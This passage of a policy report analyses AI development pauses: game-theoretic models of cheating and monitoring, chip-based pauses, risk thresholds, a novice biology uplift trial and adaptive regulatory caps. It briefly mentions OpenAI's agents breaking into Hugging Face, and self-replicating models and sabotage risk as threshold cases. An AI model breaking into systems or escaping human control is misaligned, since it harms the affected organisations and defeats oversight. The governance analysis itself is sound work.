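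Gan's model is meant to test plans such as the one published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. It has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its slower research. In the simplest version of the model, it catches up after

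ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is how many times faster copying is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. If copying closes about 13% of the gap a month and is 3.9 times as fast as research, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the original lead.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year, so a secret project that starts later in the pause moves faster. The project would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.61 months if it started one year in, and 5.74 months if it started two years in.

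The leader has to discover the secret project and restart its own work before the rival catches up. Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart. His main example assumes that the leader can restart at once.

Both countries pay for monitoring, which has a fixed chance each month of exposing a cheat. A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if it is caught in time, because the other country resumes, and 3.2 if it isn't. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement, so any higher chance deters cheating. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. With Gan's figures, this much monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the window's length in months.

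Each country gets 2.5 with the agreement and 1.0 without it, so it will join only if deterring a secret advance lowers its payoff by no more than 1.5. This requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
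| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

Two countries can sign a three-year pause that is good for both, keep it honestly for a year and a half, and then both want to leave, even though neither has cheated or learned anything new and the gap between them hasn't changed. They could have calculated that date before they signed. Gan works out each date separately, which leaves open whether countries that foresaw the end would start cheating earlier, like a developer that knows which generation of models will be its last.

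Several changes to the example move the date:

- If the follower also does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.
- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds to month 31.8. By then the planned restart is so close that a cheat could not catch up before it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.
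- If the leader needs one month to restart, the date moves forward to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9.
- If the leader could also cheat faster as chips accumulate, the date may move to month 12.4.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement can start only if monitoring becomes cheaper.

*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a higher threshold for pausing leaves less time to respond if a country cheats, because each new model speeds up work on its successor.

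Gan's dates should not be read as forecasts, because he chose the values of survival and control and the price of monitoring himself, and he writes that no evidence guides the first two. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival overtakes it. In his simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years while the follower cheated would still reach the last milestone first. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. The window shrinks in every variant that has one, so this result is more robust than any of the dates, but it depends on both countries continuing to add chips.

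In the model, even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require monitoring that costs each government about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

### Would the other side really resume?

Monitoring deters a country from cheating only if that country expects its rival to restart after finding out. In the example, the rival gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is credible.

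If the chance of catastrophe when both countries race were above about 53%, instead of 40%, the cheated country would do better to keep waiting, so its threat to race would not be credible. The other country could work this out and would cheat. A government that believes a race would probably kill everyone therefore has trouble making a credible threat to join one.

Gan finds the same problem when he uses the risks from his simulation instead of ones he chose. In that simulation, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, the leader would rather wait than resume, so its threat to resume cannot deter the follower, however good the monitoring is. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race has fallen enough for the threat to work, and the agreement holds until month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where the race carries a 28% risk, the threat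 works from the first day, but cooperating gains so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. An agreement backed only by this threat can therefore hold only if a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to resume.

Governments can respond to cheating in other ways, such as imposing sanctions or cutting off the cheating country's supply of chips. Gan's model leaves these out. Threats to use them might be more credible because they don't require the other country to take the same risk as the cheating one.

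### Making a lead less frightening

A country is tempted to cheat because control is worth so much to it. If control were worth 2 to each country instead of 4, a successful secret advance would be worth 1.6, the same as keeping the agreement, and neither country would have a reason to cheat. If control were worth 3, a country would still gain by cheating, but by Gan's formula the countries would need a window of only about 4.6 months, and the agreement would last past its second year.

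Control would be worth less if the countries could credibly promise not to use a lead to dominate each other. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first out of fear. This promise is about how a country uses AI, not whether it pauses, but it is an extreme case of time inconsistency, because the United States would have to keep it after becoming so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking it.

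They consider several ways to make the promise believable:

- The government could make it publicly, so that it would lose its reputation by breaking it. This matters little to a state that no longer needs other states.
- It could spend heavily now as a sign of good faith. But an aggressive government would spend the money too, because it has even more to gain from not being attacked.
- It could place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept the promise. This gives it a real reason to do so, but the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and AI might make the country so rich that it could afford to lose them.
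- It could make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and an adversary would also need to know that no other systems existed in secret.

Leaders also change, so even a sincere promise may not outlast the government that made it. Patell and Guest think it is very hard to make the promise credible to an adversary that is certain the United States will gain such power. Real adversaries are probably unsure about this, and may need only enough reassurance to make an attack seem riskier than holding off.

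### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause, which might last ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article that Mint carried in English. Governments would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models, and factories would instead make chips for inference, which means running existing models. The new chips would restrict the operations that training needs, and some could have an approved model built into their circuits. As they became available, governments would retire the old chips. People could keep using AI, but training a better model on the new hardware would be impractical.

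The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Training is also hard to hide. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

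A pause that rests on a rule is much easier to undo than one that retires chips. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary halt under which companies might have to use all their computing power for inference. A government could lift that rule in a day, and the companies would still have the chips to start training again. If it had retired the chips, it would have to make and install new ones first. In Gan's example, retiring chips would also mean that neither country was adding chips that could speed up a secret project.

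A country that can't quickly resume AI development also can't quickly punish a rival that cheats. If one side had secretly kept a stock of old chips and the other had destroyed its own, the honest side could do little about it. The two countries would have to retire their chips at the same pace, under inspection, and might also want to keep some in a guarded reserve. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training chips openly. These might serve as the reserve.

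Finding existing chips may be the hardest technical problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges that tracking chips already sold is considerably harder than tracking new production. Fithian answers that chips are expensive and leave long paper trails, partly because businesses report them to reduce their taxes. Those records should reveal most companies' chips, but not chips that a government is hiding. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors can only check how chips are used if they know about them, so these checks can't rule out a secret data centre.

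Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a cheat would need. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level on the most demanding tests falls by roughly a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a cheat could match Astra with about 400 chips instead of 100,000. Training a much better model would take more chips, and algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Eichengreen and colleagues say that how long the pause could last depends on this rate of improvement.

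A pause in training might not stop capability from rising. *Beyond Training* notes that developers can get frontier-level results from a weaker model by running it for longer, for example by letting it reason at length or make many attempts. Inference chips would be very good at this. Restricting those chips to approved models would help, but people would still find better ways to use those models. The developers of the approved models could also become monopolists, and Eichengreen and colleagues think regulators would have to prevent that.

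The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can check on the other. Even if they do, Fithian says the checking tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. Semafor's *View* similarly criticized the AI Futures Project's plan, comparing it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

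### The request for tools

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, including the "technical and governance tools" this would take. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

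The statement commits nobody to a pause and sets no threshold, but it may affect what rivals expect of each other. In Gan's model, both countries racing remains a stable outcome even when monitoring is affordable, because a country that expects the other to race should race too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government got involved. A company that knows its rivals' leaders would also like to slow down has more reason to make a conditional offer, but the governments that would have to sign an agreement haven't said they would like to slow down.

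In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but they wanted governments to prepare now, because otherwise their preferred way of doing it would be impossible later. Their full report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. As a first step, the two countries can work on inspection methods without promising a pause, and this work could make a later promise last longer. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by about a year.

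Amodei would start with agreements that are easier to keep. The Times of Israel reports that he thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on models that improve themselves would be harder still. Countries give up less in a narrow agreement, so they have less reason to cheat, but the agreement protects them from less.

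Critics doubt that any treaty would hold. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American power more than the treaty for limiting the number. But by its own account, most American allies stopped short of building a bomb because they believed the United States would defend them, and Israel built one when it was unsure of American support. Restraint therefore depended on trust in an American promise. The United States and the Soviet Union needed less trust in each other because they could check compliance. *Who Can Say No?* cites their 1987 agreement, under which inspectors from each country visited the other's missile sites.

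## What a fixed threshold costs when it is set wrongly

Penalties, outside judges, statutes and treaties all make a threshold harder to escape, whether or not it was set correctly. A developer that has staked billions on pausing at a certain test result will pause at that result even if everyone now agrees that the test was bad. How tightly to bind a developer therefore depends on how often its threshold will be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do.

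### False alarms, missed alarms and bad measures

In a false alarm, a model reaches the threshold although the danger is low. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required ASL-3 protections for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for those protections. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, and explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were.

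A missed alarm occurs when the danger comes before any model reaches the threshold, or by a route that no threshold covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nothing in OpenAI's framework required the company to stop.

A threshold can also rest on a measure that no longer tracks danger. Written biology questions, for example, stopped tracking it once most new models could answer them. The problem gets worse if developers train their models on similar questions, because scores then rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it to control something.

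Some measures are unclear from the start. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in February 2026 was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress, so a model could have reached the threshold on one reading but not the other. In April, Anthropic settled on the growth of capabilities.

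Lowering a threshold, as Karnofsky's buffer does, reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. It can't fix a measure that gives harmless and dangerous models similar scores, because no threshold would separate them well.

Anthropic said it abandoned fixed tests in 2024 because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Since the company no longer names the test, it can't be stuck with a bad one, but outsiders also can't tell from a test result whether it should have stopped.

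### What a rule is worth when half the alarms are false

In the numerical example, pausing yields 6 in safety and loses 10. Suppose the 6 is an average. When the threshold is reached, half the time the model is dangerous and pausing yields 12 in safety, and half the time the alarm is false and pausing yields 0. The chance of reaching the threshold is still one in two, so a true alarm and a false alarm each have a one in four chance.

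| How the developer decides | What happens at the threshold | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Pauses at every alarm | 7 + 0.5 × (6 − 10) = 5 |
| Discretion, and nobody believes its promise | Pauses only at true alarms | 0.25 × (12 − 10) = 0.5 |
| Exception for false alarms, checked by an honest outsider | Pauses only at true alarms | 7 + 0.25 × (12 − 10) = 7.5 |

The developer with discretion makes the right decision every time but still does much worse than the one that always follows the rule. Outsiders see only that the company reached its threshold and carried on, as a company making excuses would also do, so they withhold the 7.

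Both developers pause at true alarms. The strict rule adds the value of being believed and the cost of pausing for nothing, so it is better than discretion when

value of being believed > chance of reaching the threshold × share of alarms that are false × cost of pausing.

In the example, the condition is 7 > 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. It applies only if a true alarm is worth a pause, as it is here, because otherwise a developer with discretion would never pause.

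The rule does worse than discretion if nobody much cares about the promise. If being believed is worth 2, the rule is worth 0 and discretion is worth 0.5. This is a realistic worry, because there is little evidence that Anthropic's promise to pause changed what its rivals did. The rule also does worse if the threshold is so low that every new model reaches it. If the developer is certain to reach it and four alarms out of five are false, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than 7.

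Discretion is worth more if others partly trust the developer's judgement. If they believe that it will pause at true alarms and they reward it in proportion, it gets half of the 7, and discretion is worth 3.5 + 0.5 = 4. The rule is then better only if being believed is worth more than the chance of reaching the threshold times the loss from pausing, which comes to 5. So if being believed is worth between 2.5 and 5, the better choice depends on whether the developer has earned a reputation for honest judgement.

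The honest outsider does best, but she will also make mistakes. Suppose she misjudges a share e of both true and false alarms, and others trust the plan less in proportion to the true alarms she dismisses. The plan is then worth 7.5 − 10e, which is more than the strict rule's 5 as long as she is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If the evidence is so poor that she does no better than chance, e is 0.5 and her plan is worth 2.5, half as much as the rule.

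In this example, the developer loses only 12 − 10 = 2 if it misses an alarm and fails to pause for a dangerous model, but loses 10 if it pauses for a harmless one. However, the 12 counts only the developer's own gain from safety. If the same pause were worth 40 to everyone affected, they would lose 30 from a missed alarm. A developer that sets its own threshold will therefore tend to set it too high.

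### A floor with freedom above it

Many safety decisions are matters of degree, such as how many researchers to put on safeguards. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how someone should limit her own choices in a case like this. She will have to divide her money between spending and saving. She wants to keep her options open because she doesn't yet know how urgent her needs will be, but she also knows that she will be tempted to spend too much.

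In advance, a saver values a choice at θu(c) + w(k), where c is what she spends, k is what she saves, u and w are the satisfaction she gets from each, and θ is how urgent her needs turn out to be. When the time comes, she values the same choice at θu(c) + βw(k), with β below 1 because she now cares less about the future. Nobody else can check θ, so she can always claim that her needs are urgent.

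The economists proved that the best limit always includes a minimum level of saving. They also found the condition under which the saver should be free to choose any amount above that minimum.

A developer dividing its researchers between the next model and its safeguards faces the same choice. Suppose the urgency of the next model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, each extra researcher adds less than the one before (u and w are logarithms), and the managers count later benefits at 0.8 of their value. The best floor then requires at least 44% of the researchers to work on safeguards.

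| Urgency of the next model | Share on safeguards the planner wants | Managers' choice without a floor | Share with a 44% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 62% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 35% | 44% |

The floor binds in the more urgent half of cases, and it equals what the planner would want for the average case in that half. In the most urgent case, the developer has to spend slightly more on safeguards than the planner would want, which is a small false alarm. Without the floor, the developer would spend too little.

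Managers should have less discretion when they are more strongly tempted. If they give later benefits a weight of 0.6, the best floor is 48% and binds in 86% of cases. If the weight is 0.5 or lower, the best floor is 50% and the managers never choose to go above it.

A floor alone is enough if very urgent cases do not become rare too suddenly. Formally, F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must not fall as θ rises towards the point where the floor begins to bind. F(θ) is the probability that the urgency is at most θ, and f(θ) is the density at θ. When β is 0.8, the density may fall by up to about 6% for each 1% increase in urgency. If it falls faster, the planner can do better by also banning some choices above the floor.

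Two assumptions matter more for AI. The first is that the temptation is always in the same direction, which seems about right for companies racing to release models. The second is that nobody can verify how urgent the case is. If an outsider can verify the urgency, she can do better than a floor, as in the pause example.

Anthropic's 2026 policy roughly follows the theorem's recommendation, with a minimum that the company will keep whatever others do and freedom above it. But the minimum in the theorem often forces managers to do more than they would choose. Anthropic set its minimum at the ASL-3 protections it already had, so it will constrain the company only if the company later wants to weaken them.

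### Protections switched on as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic had to act on a threshold without knowing whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached it. Its policy required the ASL-3 protections for any model that had reached the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and for any model that Anthropic couldn't yet show was well below that threshold. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. It could not conclude this about Claude Opus 4, so it launched the model with the protections in place. It said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

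If this was a false alarm, the burden was fairly small. Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen for dangerous requests and answers, used a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. More than a hundred security controls protected the model's weights, including two-person approval for any access to them and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

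The protections also took time from people across the company, and Karnofsky is unsure whether making the models so resistant to misuse was worth the effort. He also suspects that the focus on theft of the weights drew people away from more ordinary security work. A developer setting a threshold can therefore choose the wrong remedy as well as misjudge the danger. Still, Anthropic did not have to hold back the model. If the loss from responding to an alarm is 1 instead of 10, the loss from false alarms in the example falls from 2.5 to 0.25, and a developer can use a very sensitive threshold.

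### Novices in a laboratory

By February 2026, nine months after switching on the protections, Anthropic still couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was high. The best public evidence came from a trial that Anthropic had supported, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

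The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and left them to pick materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

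The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the group with AI. In that group, 68.8% kept cells alive, against 55.3% in the other, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

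The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a 90% chance would have required about 870 people, nearly six times as many as took part.

It is also hard to tell which way the study's design biases the result. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which would be a large part of the work for a real attacker. But they had only eight weeks of half-days, and they weren't very good at using the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. OpenAI and Anthropic also released stronger models during the trial.

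Later evidence hasn't settled the question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though only on computer tasks. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus from commercially made DNA. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans for making a dangerous virus using the company's new model or a rival's, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. A small sample can't rule out an effect.

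### The grey zone

Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity", and Karnofsky calls it a grey zone. A developer enters it when it can no longer show that a model is safe, and leaves it when it can show others that the model is dangerous. The plans of 2023 assumed that the gap between these two points would be small. Karnofsky now thinks the gap may be vast and expects to be in it for a long time.

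He argues that this makes it a bad idea for a company to pause alone at the point where the old policy called for it. A company that stopped without convincing evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. Its rivals would carry on and probably find it easier to raise money and hire people. If the evidence became convincing later, fewer people would listen to the company. In the example, this reduces both the safety gained from a pause and the value of the promise.

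This is a good argument about persuasion, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. It also takes the audience's views as given. Karnofsky says he overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe, so the width of the grey zone depends on politics as well as science.

Drug regulators routinely refuse to approve drugs whose trials are inconclusive. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not sell a model on the strength of the novice trial, so it would have reason to pay for a larger one. If the rule instead required proof of danger, the developer would gain from leaving the question open. Regulators' caution keeps some good drugs from patients, and a similar rule for AI would hold back some harmless models. It would also be slow, because a trial of 870 people would take months and the models it tested would be out of date before it ended.

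A developer can act in the grey zone without pausing, as Anthropic did when it applied its ASL-3 protections. Similarly, Anthropic said that ruling out its threshold for automated research had come to require judgements that were "more subjective than we would like", so it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. A developer can set a sensitive threshold that triggers a less burdensome response and a higher one that triggers a pause. The grey zone is a reason to have more than one threshold, but developers still have to decide where to set the higher one.

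### Who says that the threshold has been reached?

When reaching a threshold would hurt a developer, the developer also has a reason not to notice that it has been reached. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the next thresholds, for more advanced weapons work and for greatly accelerated AI research, within two years. He saw no way to build the required security in that time without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. Declaring a threshold reached could have badly damaged the company and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards would be ready.

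He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgement as a result. Outsiders can't check this, and he works for the company and has a financial interest in it. But his account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic.

The strict rule was worth 5 in the example only because the developer reported every alarm. When a result reaches the threshold, the developer would save 4 by calling it inconclusive. If it can get away with this in 60% of cases, and others know that, they give it only 40% of the 7, and the plan is worth 2.8 − 0.8 = 2. The public is also worse off than this value reflects, because it hears that a model is below the threshold when the developer's own staff have doubts. A burdensome response to false alarms can therefore lead to missed alarms.

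Karnofsky concludes that a company should not attach such severe consequences to its own findings. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and he expects them to be more honest because no pause depends on them. He is probably right, but the company removes the pressure to understate risk by removing the pause, so readers of a frank report have to find some other way to stop the model.

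The other remedy is to keep the consequence but let an outside party decide whether it has been triggered. GovAI complains that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and is in effect "grading its own homework". In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. The disagreement is mostly about what to do until such third parties exist.

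Karnofsky gives two reasons for going slowly. A reviewer with access to secrets and a reputation for independence could criticise the company unfairly, and the company would struggle to respond without revealing those secrets. Reviewers without ties to Anthropic are also hard to find, because many of its employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Both difficulties are real, but they are reasons to choose the reviewer carefully and pay her from a neutral source. GovAI suggests that a promise to work with independent review organisations would give people a reason to set them up.

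Outside judges would fix the problem of motive but would not have better evidence. A judge who had only the novice trial would decide at close to chance, which in the example is worse than following the strict rule. She would also depend on the developer to run most of the tests. She can do more if the rule requires her to stop the work whenever the developer fails to convince her, because the developer then has to produce the evidence she lacks.

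### The Bank of England's 7%

Central banks have more experience than AI companies with announcing a threshold and then finding that it was wrong. In August 2013 the Bank of England said that it would not consider raising interest rates from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the Bank expected the fall to take about three years. It included escape clauses in case inflation or risks to the financial system rose too far.

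Unemployment fell to 7.1% within months. In February 2014 the Bank dropped the threshold and said it would look at a wider range of evidence on how much unused capacity the economy had. Figures published that April showed unemployment at 6.9%. The Bank had misjudged the measure more than the economy's health. Employers were hiring, but each worker was producing less than the Bank had expected and wages were barely growing, so lower unemployment didn't mean the economy was close to overheating.

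The Bank lost some credibility because of the mistake. People who had read the forecast as a promise of three years of cheap borrowing learned after six months that the condition was nearly met. When Carney sent further mixed signals about rates that June, a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend.

Carney had stressed that 7% unemployment was a threshold for reconsidering interest rates and not a trigger for raising them, so the Bank of England avoided a badly timed rise. It was free to decide that the economy still needed help, and it next raised rates in November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3%. Under a rule requiring a rise at 7%, it would have raised them more than three years earlier.

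The Bank also kept its promise not to raise rates before unemployment reached 7%. This was easy because, by the time it dropped the threshold, it wanted to keep rates low anyway. Under a pause plan, the developer has to do the hard part, pausing, when it reaches the threshold. If it had promised only to reconsider at that point, it would be free to continue.

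## Rules that a later decision-maker would still choose

The Bank of England's promise was easy to keep by luck, but a rule could be designed so that whoever applied it later would choose to follow it even without having promised to. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a rule exists for a firm that scales up a risky technology and undervalues the harm, though only in a simplified setting.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

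In their model, the technology is either good (θ = 1) or bad (θ = 0), and nobody knows which. In each period the firm chooses a scale l, and society gets a payoff v(θ, l), which rises with scale if the technology is good and falls further below zero if it is bad. The firm can raise l but never lower it, because nobody can take back a technology once it has spread.

People can learn about θ by scaling up, which may permanently spread something dangerous, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Sometimes they need to do both, as when a side effect appears only at a certain scale and after enough time.

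Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth 10 a year to society if it is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, and that it has a 45% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 a year, or 2 over two years. If the regulator waits a year, research will put the chance of danger at 15% or 75%, which she considers equally likely. At 15% she would allow the release, which would be worth 7 in the second year, and at 75% she would not. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so she should wait, even though releasing now would be better than never releasing.

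The firm would not wait. If it values the two outcomes at 16 and −4, like the earlier firm that bears little of the harm, releasing now is worth 14 to it over two years and waiting is worth 7.

An adaptive speed limit sets a cap on the firm's scale in each period, with c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ c₃ and so on. The firm pays nothing in period t if its scale is at or below cₜ, and an infinite penalty if it is higher. Each cap depends on what the regulator knows by that period. She sets the caps by working out how fast she would scale up the technology if she ran the firm herself with only her own information. In the example, she forbids the release in the first year and allows it in the second only if the news is good.

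### The two theorems

The firm usually knows more than the regulator, who can't tell what it has learned or how much it overweights gains or underweights harms. She therefore looks for a rule with the best result in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem shows that the adaptive speed limit is such a rule.

If the firm knows no more than she does, she can't do better than running it herself, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that. It is harder to prove that a better-informed firm won't produce a worse outcome for society under the caps. The caps let it depart from her path only by going slower, and a firm that leans towards scaling up will go slower only if it has bad news. The table shows this for a model that the cap allows the firm to release.

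| Chance of danger, known only to the firm | Value of release to society | Value of release to the firm | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 8 | Releases |
| 60% | −2 | 4 | Releases |
| 90% | −8 | −2 | Holds back |

The firm holds back only if the chance of danger is above 80%, while society wants it to hold back above 50%. So whenever the firm holds back, society is better off. At 60%, the firm releases a model that society would rather not have, but the regulator, who doesn't know the chance is 60%, would have released it too.

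A fine could not give the same guarantee, because however large it was, some firm would have enough at stake to pay it. A fine that applied below the cap might also stop a firm with little at stake from releasing a good model.

The second theorem assumes a finite number of possible scales. Among all the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that is time-consistent. Under it, the regulator never finds a better way to carry on, so it avoids the three failures that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe:

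- The firm gains nothing by speeding up or slowing down to influence the regulator, because the caps depend on her own evidence.
- To make a firm careful, a regulator might threaten to ban all further scaling above some level. If the firm gets there and the technology looks good, she will want to lift the ban. The speed limit contains no such threat, because it stops the firm only where she would stop it anyway.
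- She might add a payment that helps only with one kind of firm, and later find that she isn't facing that kind. The speed limit has no payments to regret.

Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same caps and let the firm scale up to them without a net penalty. It can differ only in the payments below the caps. For example, it might pay the firm a bonus for reaching the cap. A later regulator would cancel the bonus, because without it a firm with bad private news would stop earlier, which would benefit society.

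### What the caps assume

In the model, the regulator has the same aims in every period. A successor who gave the harm half as much weight would set higher caps even with the same information.

In the model, the regulator also has a penalty that no firm would ever risk. The largest European fine for AI developers, 3% of yearly sales, is far less severe, although a power to shut down training might come close if a real regulator could see all training. The model's regulator has evidence that is independent of the firm, whereas a real one would rely on tests that the developer runs. A developer could therefore raise the caps by shaping the results.

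The model's most important limitation is that it has only one firm. If foreign developers would slow down when they expected strict caps, the regulator would gain by promising stricter caps than she would later want to enforce, and the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described would return.

In the numerical example, a pause loses the developer 10 and yields 6 in safety, so it is worthwhile only because a believable promise to pause brings in another 7. A regulator who shared the developer's values would set a cap that let the work continue, so nobody would provide the 7. A regulator who counted the value of the pause to everyone affected, which was 40 in an earlier variant, would stop the work without needing a promise. The speed limit therefore removes the temptation to abandon a planned pause by giving the decision to someone who counts the full harm, and by excluding any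 pause that is worth planning only because the promise brings in a benefit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a lot. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator with adaptive caps could have responded by holding the next cap down, even if it had not named such an incident in advance.

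### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems also hold if safety research can make a bad technology good over time, once the regulator has recalculated the caps. But in that case she can wait as long as she likes, which a country with a rival can't do. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies a regulator who promises to limit both danger and delay. The risk ceiling caps the chance of a catastrophe in any month. The development deadline caps how many months late any level of capability may arrive, because a rival could overtake a country that took longer.

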